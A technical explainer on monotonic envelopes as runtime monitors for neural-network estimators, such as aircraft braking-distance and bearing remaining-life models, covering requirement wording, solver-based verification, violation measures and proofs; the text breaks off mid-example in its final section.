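# Monotonic envelopes as runtime monitors for learned components

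## What a monotonic envelope does and why a learned component may need one

A monotonic envelope is a function computed from a trained model. Its value never falls when chosen inputs rise, even where the model's output does. A running system can detect violations of this rule by comparing the model's output with the envelope, and correct them by returning the envelope's value instead.

A neural network that estimates aircraft braking distance is a good example of a learned component that may need a monotonic envelope. The physical models that engineers trust take too much memory and computing time to run on board, so researchers train a small network to imitate them (Ducoffe, 2022, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, Airbus slides). If speed and weight stay the same, worse brakes or a wetter runway should not shorten the estimated distance.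 Vidot (2022) analysed one such network in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis written with Airbus, and found that it broke this rule for deteriorating brakes on between 1.39% and 1.61% of the input space.

### A curve with a dip

A simpler, invented estimator shows what an envelope does about this. Its single input x is the runway's wetness, from 0 (dry) to 6 (flooded), and its output is a distance in metres.

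| Wetness x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,150 | 1,100 | 1,250 | 1,400 |
| Upper envelope | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,400 |
| Lower envelope | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,250 | 1,400 |

Between x = 2 and x = 4, the estimate falls by 100 m even though the runway gets wetter. The upper envelope at x is the largest model output over all inputs no higher than x. It follows the model up to 1,200 m, stays flat across the dip, and rejoins the model shortly before x = 5, when the model's output passes 1,200 m again. The lower envelope at x is the smallest model output over all inputs no lower than x, so it cuts off the peak before the dip and matches the model at the bottom of the dip. Outside the region affected by the dip, both envelopes equal the model's output.

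The upper envelope is the natural one to issue for braking distance, because underestimating the distance is the dangerous error. Ducoffe treats safety in this case as equivalent to over-estimating the reference model. But the envelope is computed without the true distance. If a real aircraft needs 1,300 m at wetness 3, the upper envelope's 1,200 m preserves the monotonic order but is still too short.

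*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) describes COMET, a tool that builds envelopes like these around ordinary neural networks. Its example is a house-price model whose estimate dropped between three rooms and four. COMET computes the envelope's value at an input when a prediction is needed there, rather than storing the whole envelope, which Sivaraman and colleagues thought impossible to represent compactly.

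### Monotonicity and its counterexamples

A model f with one input is monotonic if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. As the input increases, the output may stay constant but must never fall. The same theory covers requirements that run the other way, such as a distance that must not grow as tyre grip improves, because reversing the sign of the input converts them to this form.

Most models have several inputs, and the requirement covers only some of them. Call the covered ones S. Then f is monotonic in S if f(x) ≤ f(x′) for every two inputs x and x′ such that

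- x is no higher than x′ in each input that belongs to S, and
- x and x′ are equal in every input outside S.

The condition on the other inputs matters because a light aircraft on a wet runway may stop sooner than a heavy one on a dry runway, and an estimator that gives this result is not wrong. If several inputs in S rise together, the output must still not fall. If one rises while another falls (a wetter runway but better brakes), the definition does not constrain the outputs.

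A counterexample pair is two inputs that are ordered in S and otherwise equal, but whose outputs are in the wrong order. In the invented estimator, 2 and 4 form such a pair, as do 3 and 4. One such pair refutes monotonicity, but testing individual pairs cannot prove it for a continuous range of inputs.

It also suffices to look for pairs that differ in a single input, as Sivaraman and colleagues note. Suppose the output is lower at x′ than at x, although every input in S has risen or stayed put. Go from x to x′ by raising those inputs one after another. The output fell over the whole journey, so it fell on at least one step, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample pair in one input. (The argument needs every intermediate stop to be a legitimate input, which is true if the operational domain, the stated ranges and conditions within which a guarantee applies, is a plain box of ranges.)

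### Why a low test error does not settle the matter

Low test error does not guarantee monotonicity, because test error is computed from each prediction separately and monotonicity is a relation between two predictions. An estimator that is always within 10 m of the true distance may be 10 m too high on a slightly damp runway and 10 m too low on a slightly damper one. If the true distances differ by less than 20 m, the two estimates can come out in the wrong order. In general, accuracy to within e rules out a wrong order only for pairs whose true values are at least 2e apart, and when an input varies continuously, there are usually pairs much closer than that. Monotonicity does not guarantee accuracy either, since an estimator that always outputs 1,200 m is monotonic but useless.

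Test data are also poorly suited to finding violations of monotonicity. A counterexample pair among recorded cases requires two records that agree exactly in every input outside S. Such records hardly ever occur when there are many inputs, which Sivaraman and colleagues raise as a weakness of isotonic regression, an older statistical method that fits ordered values to ordered data. A test set of thousands of cases can therefore contain almost no evidence about monotonicity. Enlarging the test set helps only to a limited extent. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a paper on neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, makes the general point that no finite test set can certify correctness over a complete input space.

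The problem occurs in practice even with well-fitted networks. Sivaraman and colleagues searched for the best architecture and settings on each of four standard data sets, and the resulting networks were still not monotonic. On a fuel-economy data set, up to half of the data points could be paired with another point in the input range so that the two outputs were in the wrong order. The highest figure across all the data sets was 98%. This measure is much stricter than Vidot's share of the input space, because it counts a data point if even one such pair exists, however small the error. Still, the results show that a good fit to data about a monotonic relationship does not guarantee a monotonic model. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that one reason is noise in the training data, which a flexible network can fit.

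### ReLU networks and solvers

The networks in this work are mostly ReLU networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant, and replaces a negative total by zero. That last operation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y). The invented estimator above is a ReLU network with three neurons:

f(x) = 1000 + 100·ReLU(x) − 150·ReLU(x − 2) + 200·ReLU(x − 4)

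Up to x = 2, only the first neuron contributes, and the estimate rises by 100 m per unit of wetness. Beyond 2, the second neuron switches on and the slope becomes 100 − 150 = −50, which causes the dip. Beyond 4, the third neuron raises the slope to 150.

Larger ReLU networks are also continuous functions made of linear pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper, uses this structure to test for monotonicity. Within one piece, the sign of an input's coefficient shows whether the output rises or falls with that input. If the coefficient is non-negative in every piece of the domain, the whole function is monotonic in that input there, because the pieces join without jumps. The number of pieces can grow very quickly as neurons are added, which makes the test harder to run.

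A solver may not have to check every piece to solve the same problem. It is a program that proves or refutes statements about the model, or finds a provably largest output. The engineer first rewrites the network as linear equations plus an on/off choice for each neuron, where z = y if y is positive and z = 0 otherwise. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept this mixture of logic and arithmetic directly, and their optimising form (OMT) can also search for the largest or smallest value of a quantity. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) expresses the on/off choice as a variable that must equal 0 or 1.

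To search for a counterexample pair, the engineer gives the solver two copies of the network, one evaluated at x and one at x′, along with the ordering conditions and the constraint f(x) > f(x′). The solver finds such a pair, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

### Checking before deployment and enforcing in operation

Vidot's analysis is a check of this kind, done before deployment. The network was small, with 15 inputs and two layers of 30 and 29 neurons. A MILP solver sorted regions of the input space by whether the monotonicity rule held throughout, failed throughout or held only in part, and the procedure then divided the mixed regions more finely. The analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop. It produces a useful map of where the rule fails, but it does not make the network more monotonic.

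It is also unclear how far such checks can be extended. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, and EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* page lists scalability among the areas that need further development. Collins also supplies a remaining-life benchmark to the annual competition for network verification tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the monotonicity properties in that benchmark are still local. They cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point, so a network could pass at every given point and still fail somewhere between them.

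Enforcement needs a smaller search because the component already has its input x. The solver needs only one copy of the network and searches only inputs that are no higher than x in S and equal to x elsewhere. The largest output it can find there is the upper envelope at x. In one of COMET's tests, this took seconds, while finding the worst pair anywhere took 48 minutes. Enforcement also doesn't require knowing in advance where the model fails. However, the search, or some precomputed substitute for it, must run again for every prediction, within the time the aircraft allows.

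If a check before deployment proves the model monotonic over the whole operational domain, the envelope equals the model everywhere in that domain, so no enforcement is needed. The envelope is useful when the check finds counterexample pairs or cannot finish.

### From input to issued value

From here on, "model" means the trained function f alone, and "component" means the model together with its pre-processing, post-processing and monitor. The rest of the system deals with the component as one unit, which draft aviation standards call an ML constituent.

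Conventional software in the component first checks the ranges of the raw readings and converts them into the network's input, x. The network computes f(x), and a separate routine computes the envelope for the same x. During operation, the monitor compares the two values, passes f(x) on if they are equal, and reports any difference. If the component also corrects outputs, it replaces f(x) with a corrected value at this point. Post-processing then converts the result into the units or format that the next system requires, and the component outputs it.

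At wetness 4, the invented estimator outputs 1,100 m and its upper envelope is 1,200 m, so the monitor reports a difference of 100 m. At wetness 2, both are 1,200 m and the monitor reports nothing, although 2 and 4 together make a counterexample pair. With the lower envelope, the monitor would report a difference at wetness 2 and nothing at wetness 4. The comparison shows that two outputs are in the wrong order, but not which of them is further from the truth.

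A component that only detects differences between the model and the envelope still issues 1,100 m at wetness 4. It may raise a warning or trigger a handover to another function, but its output has the same dip as the model's. A component that issues the envelope's value whenever the two differ is monotonic, because it issues the envelope's value at every input, including those where the model's value is the same. Other corrections may not be monotonic. Suppose the designers choose a cautious fixed distance of 2,000 m for every reported difference. The component then issues 2,000 m at wetness 4 and 1,250 m at wetness 5, which is a new counterexample pair, worse than the old one.

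*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes monitors of this general sort as fault-tolerance mechanisms that follow a learned component's inputs, outputs and behaviour in operation and can trigger a mitigation, in addition to verification beforehand. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives its guarantee for a model and a monitor running together, and notes that a monitor that rejects every input makes the network safe but useless. An envelope avoids this problem because it supplies a usable number each time.

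Where the component's boundary is drawn can affect how much assurance pre-processing and post-processing need. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) discusses runtime assurance, a design pattern in which a trusted wrapper of monitor, switch and alternative function surrounds a function that engineers cannot approve to the necessary level. Pre-processing and post-processing may perform some of the same operations as the monitor, such as range checks. If they sit within the monitored function's boundary, they may need the same level of assurance as the monitor.

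Monotonicity also complicates how inputs are encoded. Vidot's network receives the state of the brakes as ten numbers: for each of five brake modes, the number of brakes in that mode and the difference between the left and right sides. When a brake goes from normal to altered, one count falls and another rises. Worse brakes therefore do not simply mean larger inputs, and the designers have to translate the ordering of brake states into the encoding. Post-processing can also break monotonicity. For example, if it averages each estimate with earlier ones, the result depends on history, so the estimates for two landings may be in the right order at the monitor but in the wrong order after averaging.

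### Why the question is sharpest in aviation

Aircraft development is based on written requirements, and the applicant must show an authority that the product meets them. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) think future regulations may require formal verification that a model is monotonic in selected inputs. If such a rule applied to the model alone, the braking network would fail it, because the network violates the requirement in at least 1.39% of its input space.

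Vidot argues instead that safety should be judged at the system level, so an algorithm that misbehaves in parts of its input space need not prevent certification if the applicant can show that something prevents or mitigates any unsafe result. He names runtime assurance as the mitigation.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a similar method for collision avoidance, in which a lookup table stores the correct advisory for every input where the network errs. The network and table together are provably correct, although the network alone is not. This works because the inputs are discrete and each has a reference answer. A monotonic envelope needs no reference answers and can handle continuous inputs, but it guarantees only the order of the outputs. An applicant who relies on it also has to persuade the authority that the requirement applies to the component and that the wrapper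 can be trusted even though the network alone could not be.

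## Stating the monotonicity requirement and measuring how far a model breaks it

The requirement Vidot gives for the Airbus braking network is that the braking distance should increase when the state of the brakes deteriorates. A pilot would understand this, but it is too imprecise for a solver. It doesn't define "deteriorates", specify whether the distance may stay the same, or mention the aircraft's speed or weight. Engineers have to fill these gaps before they compute an envelope, because the envelope enforces the order they write down even if that order is wrong.

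### What a complete requirement contains

Suppose the invented runway estimator also takes weight and speed as inputs. A complete requirement for it could read:

> For any two inputs in the operational domain with the same weight and touchdown speed, the estimate for the wetter runway must not be more than 1 m below the estimate for the drier one. The operational domain is wetness 0 to 6, weight 40 to 80 tonnes and touchdown speed 50 to 80 m/s.

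S contains only wetness here, so weight and speed stay fixed in every comparison. If the estimate should also grow with weight, S can include weight. When each input's range doesn't depend on the other inputs, this is equivalent to a separate requirement for each input in S.

The wording allows equal estimates. A strict requirement, under which the estimate must rise with every increase in wetness, would fail a component that issues the upper envelope, because the envelope is flat across a dip. Writers can easily ask for strictness by accident. Vidot's sentence uses "increase", although his formal definition allows equality. The designers of one benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), for networks that predict how many rows a database query will return, wrote that a larger input should give a larger output. Taken literally,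 this would fail a network that returns the same number for two similar queries.

The requirement allows a tolerance of 1 m because computers round. On a flat stretch, a range of inputs has the same output, and rounding alone can put some of the computed outputs in the wrong order. The requirement covers every pair of inputs, not only close neighbours, so small drops cannot add up to more than 1 m.

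Tolerances have also caused trouble in the annual verification competition, whose earlier rules accepted a counterexample that missed the stated constraints by a small amount. One tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output satisfies them only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

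The ranges matter as much as the order. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities require applicants to over-approximate the operational domain, so that it covers at least every condition the aircraft may meet. The domain will then include unusual combinations, such as the heaviest aircraft at the lowest speed, where the model may have had little training data.

### Discrete inputs and inputs that move together

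To define "deteriorates", Vidot used a system expert's ranking of the five brake modes from best to worst: normal, altered, emergency, burst, released. One aircraft's brakes are worse than another's if no brake is in a better mode than its counterpart and at least one is in a worse mode.

The aircraft has two brakes on each side, and the network's inputs do not distinguish between the two on the same side. Each side therefore has 15 combinations, and the aircraft has 15 × 15 = 225 brake states. The expert's order ranks 10,800 of the 25,200 pairs of different states. For instance, it does not rank one released brake against two altered brakes on the same side, so the network may give either case the longer distance.

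The order applies to whole brake states because the ten brake inputs, which include the number of brakes in each mode, cannot change independently. An engineer might require that the distance not fall when the number of altered brakes rises and every other input stays fixed. But the number of normal brakes would also stay fixed, so an aircraft with four normal brakes would need a fifth brake to meet the condition. If the operational domain excludes such aircraft, the requirement constrains nothing. If the solver searches a plain box of ranges, it may report counterexamples on aircraft that cannot exist, and an envelope computed over the same box could take its value from one of them. Vidot avoids both problems by letting all ten inputs change together, from one possible brake state to another.

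Other inputs are linked more loosely. An estimator might receive both a wetness grade and a measured water depth, and a much wetter runway with the same depth of water may never occur. Engineers can put both inputs in S, merge them into one during pre-processing, or add a constraint that excludes implausible combinations. With a constraint, it may no longer be enough to search for pairs that differ in a single input, because the intermediate combinations may not be valid inputs. A similar shortcut still works for the brakes, because any deterioration can be split into steps that worsen one brake by one grade, and every intermediate state is possible. There are 600 such steps, and if the network satisfies the requirement on all of them at every setting of the other inputs, it is monotonic.

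Discrete inputs also change which check is suitable. A differentiable model is monotonic in a continuous input if its slope in that input is never negative. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) turns finding the smallest slope in the domain into a MILP problem. The solver only has to prove that this slope is at least zero, not find its exact value. This helps because exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 integer variables.

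For a discrete input, the slope test is stricter than necessary. Suppose airports reported only three grades of runway wetness: 0, 2 and 5. The invented estimator would output 1,000, 1,200 and 1,250 m, which are in the right order, although its slope between 2 and 4 is negative. The slope test would reject the estimator even though it satisfies the requirement at every input that can occur.

### The braking-distance study

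*Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) compares a network's outputs directly instead of its slopes. The network has 15 inputs, 13 discrete and two continuous. The ten brake inputs make up S, and the other five stay fixed in each comparison. The method requires the inputs in S to be discrete, and Vidot left continuous ones to later work. Vidot's thesis contains the same study in more detail, and Ducoffe and colleagues present it again in a wider article on certification.

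The MILP formulation describes each neuron with a few inequalities. If y is the neuron's total before the ReLU operation, z its output and a a variable that must be 0 or 1, they are:

- z ≥ y and z ≥ 0
- z ≤ y + M(1 − a)
- z ≤ M·a

M is a constant larger than any value the neuron can reach. The inequalities force z to equal y when a = 1 and zero when a = 0, which reproduces ReLU exactly. Vidot suggests that tighter values of M could improve the method.

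Of the solver's two copies of the network, one has the better brakes and the other the worse ones. For each region of the input space, the procedure asks up to two questions:

- Is there an input in the region for which f(better brakes) ≥ f(worse brakes) + ε?
- Is there an input in the region for which f(better brakes) ≤ f(worse brakes)?

If the answer to the first question is no, the solver has proved that the rule holds throughout the region, except possibly for violations smaller than ε. The small number ε keeps equal outputs from counting as violations. If the answer is yes, the solver checks the second question. A no to that question means that the rule fails throughout the region, and a yes means that it holds in some places and fails in others.

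The procedure counts the regions, then subdivides the mixed ones. The share of regions where the rule fails throughout is a lower bound on what Vidot and colleagues call Non-Monotonic Space Coverage. Adding the mixed regions gives an upper bound.

Vidot illustrates this with one simplified comparison between a dry and a wet runway, over a square of possible speeds and weights. At first the whole square is mixed, so the coverage lies between 0 and 100%. He cuts the square into four. The rule fails throughout three quarters and the fourth is mixed, so the bounds become 75% and 100%. He then cuts the mixed quarter into four. The rule fails throughout one piece and holds throughout another, and the other two are mixed. Each piece is a sixteenth of the square, so the lower bound rises to 81.25% and the upper bound falls to 93.75%. Further cuts can only tighten the bounds or leave them unchanged.

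The real analysis took five rounds. It started with the 10,800 ranked pairs of brake states, then separated the values of the other three discrete inputs, and finally divided the two continuous inputs into finer and finer grids.

| Round | Regions in the full partition | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
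| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The solver did not need to examine all 103 million regions, because each round searched only inside the regions that the previous one had left mixed. The first round's percentages correspond to 1,250 pairs of brake states with a violation somewhere, including three with a violation everywhere. For the other 9,550 pairs, the solver proved that the network gets the order right at every setting of the remaining inputs, up to ε. Vidot suggests drawing the brake states as a graph and highlighting the transitions that violate the rule, so that experts on the braking function can see where the violations occur.

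The final figure of 1.39% to 1.61% is a share of comparisons, although Vidot describes it as a percentage of the input space. Each region he counts is a pair of brake states combined with a range of the other inputs, so the share of individual inputs with a problem could be very different. Suppose that, for one setting of the other inputs, 150 of the 10,800 pairs (1.39%) are in the wrong order. This could happen because the estimate for four normal brakes is too high and exceeds the estimates for 150 worse states, in which case the upper envelope would differ from the model in all 150 of those states. It could also happen because the estimate for four released brakes is too low and falls below the estimates for 150 better states, in which case the upper envelope would differ from the model only in the state with four released brakes. Non-Monotonic Space Coverage is the same in both cases,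 but a monitor would report differences far more often in the first.

*(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial given at Airbus, again uses a braking-distance network as its running example. A hypersafety property can be refuted only by comparing several runs of a program, and monotonicity is one because a counterexample takes two runs. The tutorial covers abstract interpretation, which calculates ranges that are certain to contain the network's outputs without following every neuron's on/off choice. The ranges may be wider than necessary, so the analysis can fail to prove a true property.

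Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification problems used in the annual competition, could not express properties that apply the same network more than once, as monotonicity does. Version 2.0 was designed to remove this limit. *VNN-COMP 2026* introduced it alongside the old version, and every benchmark in the competition's regular track came with a version in the new format.

### Monotonic in an input or monotonic over time

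Remaining useful life is how long a part can keep running before it needs replacing. Collins Aerospace trained networks to estimate it for aircraft bearings from a window of successive sensor measurements. According to EASA, the estimates support maintenance on the ground.

Monotonicity can mean two different requirements here. The first is that the estimate of remaining life must not rise when a sensor reading, such as vibration, is higher and everything else is the same. The second is that the estimate must not rise as the bearing gets older. A model can satisfy the first and fail the second. For example, a model that estimates remaining life in hours as 500 − 100 × vibration is monotonic in vibration. But if three flights in a row give readings of 2.0, 2.6 and 2.3, perhaps because the last flight carried a lighter load, the estimates are 300, 240 and 270 hours, so the estimate rises by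 30 hours after the last flight even though the bearing is older.

An envelope over vibration wouldn't change any of these numbers, because the model has no counterexample pairs. Enforcing order over time requires a component with memory, such as one that outputs the lowest estimate so far, which here gives 300, 240 and 240. The requirement must therefore specify whether it compares two possible inputs at one moment or two successive moments in the life of one bearing.

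The two are easy to confuse in the Collins work. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) formalise monotonicity as one of the estimator's requirements. They add in a note that the term applies to the sequence of values that a condition indicator (a measure of wear computed from sensor data) takes within a time window, not to remaining life as a function of one indicator. That sequence is part of the network's input, so passing the test would not show that the remaining-life estimates for one bearing fall from one flight to the next.

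Tefera (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models*, uses "monotonicity" to describe a trend over time. He trained a network to produce a health indicator for bearings, with a constraint that it should change in only one direction as the bearing wears. He compared versions with and without each constraint and found that this one gave the indicator a clearer trend.

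To verify their properties, Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with local ones at the points of the test data set, and encoded these as linear constraints. A local property is easier to check because the output at the test point is a known number and the solver needs only one copy of the network. They then combined abstract interpretation with a search for counterexamples by simulation. They conclude from their numerical results that the approach is applicable.

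This result is weaker than the one for the braking network. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to show that test points can represent the whole input space and to bound the resulting error. The networks' size helps explain the choice. The three that Collins contributed to VNN-COMP 2022 have between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons, roughly 100 to 500 times as many as the braking network. Kirov and Rollini (2024) published the networks, test data and property generator in *Benchmark* so that others could try their tools on them. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists monotonicity, stability and robustness among the properties in the project's practical demonstration.

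### Measuring the violations

A proof that a model is not monotonic doesn't show how serious the problem is. Three measures of severity are in use: the share of test points that belong to a counterexample pair, the share of the input space where the rule fails, and the largest violation V. The second can be calculated over either pairs or individual inputs. The values below are for the original one-input estimator over wetness 0 to 6, with the seven whole numbers as test points.

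| Measure | Value | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Test points in at least one counterexample pair | 3 of 7 (43%) | Whether to retrain, or which of several models to choose |
| Ordered pairs of inputs in the wrong order | 22% | Where to restrict the model's use, after mapping the regions |
| Inputs where the upper envelope differs from the model | 44% | How often a monitor may report a difference |
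| Largest violation V | 100 m | Whether the worst correction is tolerable |

The share of test points that belong to a counterexample pair is the easiest measure to relate to real use, provided that the test data resemble real operation. Sivaraman and colleagues found high violation rates for ordinary networks using this kind of measure. However, a point counts even if the other input in its pair will never occur. The share can also be high when the violations are small. If the estimator's dip were only 1 m deep, about a third of all inputs would still belong to a counterexample pair.

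The share of the input space doesn't depend on a test set, and the analysis behind it shows where the violations are, so engineers can exclude those regions from the operational domain or hand over to another function there. But the percentage treats every part of the domain as equally important and depends on how large the domain is. If the wetness scale ran to 12 instead of 6, and the estimator kept rising beyond 6, the share of inputs where the upper envelope differs from the model would halve to 22%, although the model's behaviour between 0 and 6 would be the same. V would still be 100 m. Anyone who sets a limit on this percentage therefore has to specify the domain first.

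V matters most to someone who plans to issue the envelope's value in place of the model's output. At any input, the gap between the upper envelope and the model is the size of the worst violation in which that input has the lower output. V is the largest such gap in the domain, so the replacement changes the output by at most V. If V is 3 m, an airline may hardly notice the corrections. If it is 600 m, the corrected estimate could lead the airline to rule out runways that are long enough, and retraining the model would probably be better.

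To find V, the solver maximises f(x) − f(x′) over all ordered pairs instead of answering yes or no. If it runs out of time, it can still return an upper bound on V, which may be enough for the decision. V is zero exactly when the model is monotonic. The weakness of V is that a single extreme pair determines it, and that pair may lie in a region of the domain that aircraft rarely visit.

The Airbus study measures coverage but not V. The violations in its 1.39% to 1.61% could be a few centimetres or hundreds of metres. Vidot planned to address this by adding up the size of the violations across the regions where they occur. That total would distinguish small violations from large ones, but it could still be low if a very large violation were rare. An engineer who wants to output the envelope's value would therefore need V as well.

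### When the requirement is wrong

All these measures assume that the real relationship is monotonic. If it isn't, an accurate model will break the requirement, and correcting it will introduce errors.

Suppose engineers require that the estimated braking distance must not fall as a wet runway gets colder. This sounds reasonable, and it is right down to the point where water turns to ice. But ice near its melting point is more slippery than very cold ice, so below that point the true distance gets shorter again. With invented figures, and a model that is exactly right, the result is:

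| Runway temperature | +5 °C | −1 °C | −20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance and model output (m) | 1,200 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Upper envelope (m) | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Lower envelope (m) | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

V is 400 m, although the model has no error. A component that outputs the upper envelope would overestimate the distance by 400 m at −20 °C, and crews might turn away from a runway they could have used. A component that outputs the lower envelope would underestimate it by 400 m at −1 °C, where the runway is most slippery. More or better training data would not reduce V, so the engineers would have to limit the requirement to temperatures above freezing, or state it for a quantity that is monotonic, such as the grip between tyre and runway.

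A requirement over time can be wrong in the same way. A bearing's remaining life falls with use but rises when a mechanic replaces the bearing. A component that always reports the lowest estimate so far would keep reporting the old bearing's last value until someone reset the component.

Imposing even a correct requirement during training can reduce accuracy. *Degradation Modeling and Prognostic Analysis Under Unknown Failure Modes* (2024) reports a trade-off between accuracy and monotonicity in a network that predicts remaining life, trained with a penalty for predictions that break the monotonic trend. Accuracy fell most when a lot of life remained (above 250 on the study's scale), and the study recommends a moderate penalty. The requirement was correct in this case, since true remaining life falls with use, so the result is not evidence about false requirements. A false requirement should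 do more harm, because it pushes the model away from the correct answer.

A false requirement can also undermine other safety arguments. Ducoffe's slides include a method for guaranteeing that a network overestimates the reference model. The method assumes that braking distance rises with speed, so the reference distance at the highest speed in a range is an upper bound for the whole range, including speeds that nobody has sampled. If the distance peaked inside the range, the bound would be too low, and a network that always stayed above it could still underestimate the reference.

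For a surrogate such as the braking network, engineers can look for this mistake before they examine the network. They can run the reference model on any input, so they can search it for counterexample pairs too. If they find any, either the requirement or the reference model is wrong, and an expert on the physical system must decide which.

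## Constructing the envelope and proving it monotonic

Once the requirement specifies the inputs in S and the operational domain, the model's two envelopes are determined, so there are no parameters to tune. Each definition takes one line, and the proof that the envelopes are monotonic is only a few lines longer.

### The two formulas

Say that z lies at or below x if z is no higher than x in every input that belongs to S and equal to x in all the others. Every input then lies at or below itself. Write B(x) for all the inputs in the operational domain that lie at or below x, and A(x) for all those that lie at or above it. The envelopes are:

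- upper envelope: U(x) = the maximum of f(z) over all z in B(x)
- lower envelope: L(x) = the minimum of f(z) over all z in A(x)

Since x itself belongs to both sets, L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) at every input.

A model with one input and six possible values is enough to try this out.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Upper envelope | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
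| Lower envelope | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

At input 4, B(x) consists of inputs 1 to 4. Their outputs are 2, 6, 3 and 3, so the upper envelope is 6. At input 2, A(x) consists of inputs 2 to 6. Their smallest output is 3, so the lower envelope is 3. For a list like this, the upper envelope is the highest output so far, reading from left to right, and the lower envelope is the lowest output so far, reading from right to left.

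Sivaraman and colleagues define COMET's envelopes differently, using counterexamples. They consider only the inputs below x whose output is strictly higher than f(x). The one with the highest output is the "upper envelope counterexample", and the envelope at x takes that output. If there are no such inputs, the envelope keeps f(x). In the six-point model, the envelope at input 4 is 6, because f(4) is 3 and only input 2, with an output of 6, is higher. No input below 5 has an output above f(5), which is 7, so the envelope there stays at 7.

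The two definitions always agree. If some input in B(x) has a higher output than x, the maximum over B(x) comes from such an input; otherwise, the maximum is f(x). Ties for the highest output do not affect the envelope, which uses only the output value. The counterexample is still worth recording because it gives engineers a specific pair of inputs to investigate.

### Why the result is monotonic

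Suppose an input x lies at or below another input x′. Then every z at or below x is also at or below x′, because within S, z is no higher than x and x is no higher than x′, and outside S all three are equal. So B(x′) contains B(x). A maximum cannot fall when the set gains members, so U(x) ≤ U(x′), which means that U is monotonic in S.

For the lower envelope, raising x removes members from A(x), and a minimum cannot fall when the set loses members. Therefore L(x) ≤ L(x′).

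Sivaraman and colleagues prove the same theorem in their appendix using four cases, depending on whether x and x′ each have an upper envelope counterexample. They need the cases because their set of counterexamples can shrink as x rises. In the six-point model, the set contains input 2 when x is 4 and is empty when x is 5.

Neither proof uses any property of the model, so the theorem holds for decision trees and lookup tables as well as neural networks. COMET assumes a ReLU network only because its solver has to search the model for the maximum. Sivaraman and colleagues expect the method to work with any other type of neuron that has an SMT encoding.

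The proof does need B(x′) to contain all of B(x), and some shortcuts break this. Suppose an engineer saves time by searching only x and the value one step below it. At input 3 of the six-point model, the search covers inputs 2 and 3 and returns 6. At input 4, it covers inputs 3 and 4 and returns 3. The result falls by 3, as much as the model's own worst violation, because the second search omits input 2.

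### The smallest monotonic function above the model

Plenty of other monotonic functions lie above the model. A constant 8 would do in the six-point example. The upper envelope is the smallest of them. To see this, let g be any monotonic function that is nowhere below f. For every z in B(x),

f(z) ≤ g(z) ≤ g(x).

The first step holds because g is nowhere below f, and the second because g is monotonic. So g(x) is at least as large as every output in B(x), and hence at least U(x). The mirror-image argument shows that the lower envelope is the largest monotonic function nowhere above f.

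Goswami and Páles (2019), in *On approximately monotone and approximately Hölder functions*, prove a more general version for functions of one real variable, which may decrease by a limited amount that depends on the distance between the inputs. Setting that amount to zero gives the two envelopes. The argument above extends the zero case to functions of several inputs because it relies only on how input points are ordered.

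This determines how small a monotonic correction can be if it must never go below the model. At input 4, the corrected output must be at least 6, because the model already outputs 6 at input 2.

A monotonic function that may pass below the model in some places and above it in others can stay closer to the model than either envelope does. The outputs 2, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 7, 8 are in order and never differ from the six-point model by more than 1.5, while each envelope differs from it by up to 3. Goswami and Páles cite an earlier result that, for one variable, if no pair of outputs is in the wrong order by more than V, some monotonic function stays within V/2 of the model. Which of these functions a component should use depends on which errors are dangerous.

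### Why several inputs need a joint search

If S contains one input, B(x) is a line, however many other inputs the model has. If S contains two, B(x) is a rectangle, which takes longer to search. Sivaraman and colleagues show in an appendix that searching along each input separately, starting from x, and using the larger result does not work.

Their counterexample specifies certain points and which of them have the higher outputs. For a numerical version, suppose both inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 7, the output should rise with both, and the model outputs 5 everywhere except for 10 at (3,3), 8 at (1,5) and 7 at (7,2).

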